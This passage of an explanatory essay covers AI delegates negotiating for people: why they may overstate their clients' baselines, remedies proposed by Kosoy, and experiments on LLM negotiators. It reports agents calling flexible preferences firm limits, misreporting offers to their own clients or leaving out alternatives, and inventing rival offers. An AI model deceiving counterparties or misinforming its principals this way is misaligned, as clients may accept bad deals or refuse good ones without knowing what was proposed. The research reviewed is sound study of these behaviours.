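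A milder baseline gives delegates more reason to lie. Suppose honesty would give Ada 50 units, and a lie would give her 55 if the talks survive. If a breakdown means a catastrophe worth −1,000 to her, the lie benefits her only if it raises the risk of a breakdown by less than about 0.5 percentage points. If a breakdown leaves her with nothing, the lie is worthwhile up to an added risk of about 9 points, and if it leaves her with 40 units, up to about 33 points. A milder baseline therefore makes breakdowns more likely but less harmful, so the added temptation to lie isn't a strong reason to choose a terrible baseline.

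The designer also can't deter lies by pretending that failure would be terrible. Wei Dai noted that if the real consequence is milder and the lawyers know it, they will lie more. PCEV's delegates bargain as if failing to agree would lead to a lottery, but strategic lawyers would consider what would really happen.

### Kosoy's remedies

Kosoy agreed that the lawyers were not a very satisfactory solution and suggested several others:

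- A less powerful AI could help to upload people's minds, and the powerful AI could then learn their values by inspecting the uploads.
- A less powerful AI could build perfect lie detectors. Kosoy wasn't sure that these could detect self-deception, and people who profit from a false belief about what they would accept might come to hold it sincerely.
- The powerful AI could learn from data about people's behaviour before its existence gave them a reason to lie, though this data may not contain enough information.
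- The AI could start with assumptions about human values that rule out blatant lies. It would probably disbelieve someone who claimed to prefer death to a slightly smaller share. But it might also disbelieve the rare person who really would prefer a world without people, which brings back the problem of filtering out outliers.
- A clever set of rules might make honesty pay. Most known methods use money, however, and without money there are many impossibility theorems.

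Even in ordinary trade, a designer can reduce lying but probably has to give up some good deals to do it. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem that no mechanism for decentralised bargaining with private information can guarantee both an efficient outcome and an incentive to be honest.

### An early result on automated negotiators

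Researchers studied such lies long before language models existed. In *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein analysed programs that share out work by maximising the product of their gains. In one example, two agents want to rearrange some blocks, and each would need eight operations to reach its goal alone. Together they can reach both goals in eight operations, six by one agent and two by the other. If both are honest, they toss a coin for the easier role, and each saves four operations on average.

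Now suppose the first agent claims to want a simpler goal that it could achieve alone in two operations. It will then refuse to do more than two, so the second agent has to do the other six. The second agent's work also achieves the liar's real goal as a side effect, so the liar saves six operations while the honest agent saves two.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein also considered agents whose goals are public but who keep private how much they value them. An agent that claims to value its goal less does less of the work. This is the same lie as overstating a baseline, since both make the deal look less attractive to the agent than it is. If every agent does this, they may reach no agreement, even though honest agents would have reached one.

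A negotiation mechanism can respond in two ways when both agents claim their goals aren't worth the cost of pursuing alone. A "strict" mechanism ends the talks, while a "tolerant" one lets the agents look for a joint plan anyway. The strict version discourages lying better but sometimes ends talks between honest agents. When both goals really are worth pursuing alone, either version has an efficient equilibrium in which each agent claims a value exactly equal to the cost of pursuing its goal alone.

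The lies go no further than that cost because it is public knowledge. In a bargain over a shared AI, there is no public figure for how much each person would dislike the baseline. The AI might be able to measure everyone's land or savings, but it would still have to find out how much the owners valued them.

### What real delegates say about their clients

AI agents already misstate what their clients would accept. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations with eight recent language models in seven two-party games. Another language model played the client, so no people took part. If the agents ran out of turns without a deal, both sides got nothing.

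When the client provided only written instructions, agents presented a flexible preference as a firm limit in 2.92% of runs. When the client was available to talk during the negotiation, the rate rose to 17.35%. In one run, the client described a target as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", and the agent told the other side that it was "non-negotiable".

The lawyers Wei Dai describes lie because lying is advantageous, but Pan and colleagues found only a weak link between this tactic and higher payoffs (a median correlation of 0.08). Having an active client raised payoffs by 13.7% on average, which they attribute to the information the client supplied. More capable delegates might learn to gain more from bluffing.

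The agents also misinformed their own clients, misreporting offers or leaving out important alternatives in about 13% of the runs with an active client. The rate ranged from 1.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 46% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A client who relies on such a delegate may refuse a good offer or accept a bad one without knowing what the other side proposed.

Another experiment, in *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), suggests that language models are still poor at exploiting private information. In one example, a seller whose true limit was $1.29 called $1.95 a "fair price". But agents with an informational advantage tended to make softer opening offers and concede more, so they didn't get better prices.

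### Delegates that don't know their clients

A delegate can also misstate its client's wishes because it doesn't know them. On Habermolt, each agent interviews its user and keeps notes in a memory that the user can edit. The agent then joins deliberations on a schedule the user sets, writes an opinion on the user's behalf and ranks the proposed group statements. A user can also ask for an interview on one topic before the agent takes part.

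The questions an agent asks when interviewing its client can change the client's answer. Low and Duys give the example of a parent asked about banning social media for under-15s. The parent leans towards a ban if the agent asks how worried they are about children's mental health online, but against one if it asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

Without an interview on the topic, the agents' opinions tended to sound alike. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each deliberation were, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Opinions written from memory alone averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those based on a topic interview. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. Longer notes about the user didn't make an agent's opinions more distinctive.

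This evidence is indirect, since people may really agree with each other and only 33 of the opinions came from topic interviews. But it suggests that agents fill gaps in their knowledge with the underlying model's own views. In a bargain, this would most hurt people whose fallback is much better or worse than usual, because a delegate that assumes a typical fallback will report the wrong baseline for them.

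Users are supposed to correct such mistakes, but only 8 of the 91 people whose Habermolt-hosted agents had submitted an opinion ever revised one. Perhaps they would check more carefully if the outcome mattered to them. But with billions of people, relying on everyone to check their delegate's work would leave many errors uncorrected.

### Games with a fixed fallback

Researchers have also tested how well AI agents bargain when real money is at stake. The experimenters fix what players get without a deal, so the results can show how skilled and faithful the delegates are and how others treat them, but not which baseline a designer should choose.

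Qian and colleagues had 216 people play a trading game in groups of three. Each player starts with ten chips of each colour and privately learns what most of the colours are worth to them. The players take turns proposing a total of nine swaps. A player who never trades keeps their chips and gets no bonus, and the bonus cannot fall below zero.

Groups of AI agents then played the same games among themselves. The people and GPT-4o achieved between 54% and 69% of the largest possible total gain, depending on the number of colours, and Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved 42–45%. Simple statistical programs written for this game did best, with 74–80%. GPT-4o matched the people's totals but bargained very differently. People mostly offered about as many chips as they asked for, whereas the language models often gave away more than they requested. A concession doesn't reduce the group's total gain if another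 agent benefits, but a client could lose a lot if their delegate faces a tougher bargainer. Both language models date from 2024, so newer ones may bargain differently.

*Choose Your Agent* used the same kind of game to test how people use AI help. The 243 participants formed 81 groups of three, and each group played three games, with a different kind of help in each. An Advisor suggested moves, a Coach commented on the player's own plan, and a Delegate acted without asking for approval. Players could always ignore the AI and play for themselves. As before, those who made no trades kept their chips and earned no bonus.

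Human groups without AI achieved 53.7% of the largest possible gain. Access to the Delegate raised this share by 8.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the Coach and 0.6 for the Advisor. The Delegate's effect was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.033) but not after a correction for testing three kinds of help (p = 0.10). Zhu and colleagues also took the human-only groups from an earlier experiment, which makes the comparison less reliable.

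In the study, 19% of participants said they would choose the Delegate again, while 44% preferred the Advisor. People may therefore resist a system that requires them to hand over a whole negotiation, even if it gets them more.

Having a delegate could also affect how others treat you. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, studied 2,234 people from 776 groups of three. In each of ten rounds, at least two members had to agree on how to divide 12 points, whose value in pounds fell over time. Anyone left out of the agreement got nothing that round, and if no two members agreed, nobody got anything. One randomly chosen round determined the bonus.

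The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, though every player was a person. In mixed groups, players labelled as AI earned an average of £0.725 per round, about 18% less than the £0.879 earned by players labelled as human. The AI-labelled players received lower opening offers, and they earned less even when all three players joined the agreement. The earnings gap was £0.160 when the instructions described the AI as acting for itself and £0.148 when they described it as acting for a person.

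A person could therefore lose out by using a delegate, however well it bargains. This would matter most while some people use delegates and others negotiate for themselves. If everyone used one, nobody would stand out for doing so. Groups in which every player had the AI label earned only slightly less per person (£0.768) than groups in which every player had the human label (£0.805).

### Experiments that change the fallback

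Even large experiments tend to vary things other than the fallback (BATNA). *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), for example, covers 2,160 negotiations by nine models and varies the type of buyer, who proposes first and how patient the two sides are. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) did vary the fallback. Four small OpenAI models negotiated the price of a house against copies of themselves, with a seller's minimum of $225,000 and a buyer's maximum of $235,000. In six scenarios, one or both sides had a stronger or weaker fallback, and the time pressure also differed.

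A better fallback should help whoever has it, so prices should be higher with a strong seller than with a weak one, and lower with a strong buyer than with a weak one. The median prices, when the models also had details about the house, were:

| Scenario | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong seller | $232,500 | $235,000 | $225,000 | $226,300 |
| Weak seller | $232,500 | $235,000 | $225,000 | $235,000 |
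| Strong buyer | $230,000 | $235,000 | $225,000 | $235,000 |
| Weak buyer | $233,800 | $235,000 | $225,000 | $233,800 |

Only GPT-4.1-mini moved in the expected direction, and only when the buyer's position changed. GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini settled on the same price in all four cases, and o4-mini did better for the weak seller than for the strong one. The scenarios also changed time pressure, so they don't isolate the effect of the fallback. Current models may also respond to the fallback more sensibly. If delegates respond this little to their alternatives, a carefully chosen baseline will have little effect unless the system applies the bargaining rule itself instead of letting the delegates haggle.

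The models sometimes invented alternative offers. In ordinary negotiations over the house, o4-mini did so 7% of the time, compared with 3% for people.

Yang and Nyarko tried a different arrangement, in which the first deal becomes the fallback for a second. Their 344 participants negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web domain. In half of the experiment, a neutral AI then interviewed each side in confidence and proposed a revised deal. If either side rejected it, the original deal stood. Participants adopted the revised deal 87% of the time. It usually kept the same price and added other terms that suited both sides.

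People have less reason to hide information once they have settled the price. A buyer with an urgent deadline would conceal it while haggling but can safely reveal it afterwards, because the seller can't use it to reopen the first deal. Settling a price first is a promising way to get more honest information into a negotiation, though Yang and Nyarko cite earlier evidence that a better fallback may make people disclose less.

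Under this arrangement, Ada's AI lawyer would still overstate her baseline in the first round, and would have another reason to do so, because the result would be her fallback in the second. If both lawyers claimed baselines of 60 out of the 100 units, they would have no first deal to improve. In the experiment, too, pairs that failed to reach a first agreement never got to talk to the neutral AI.
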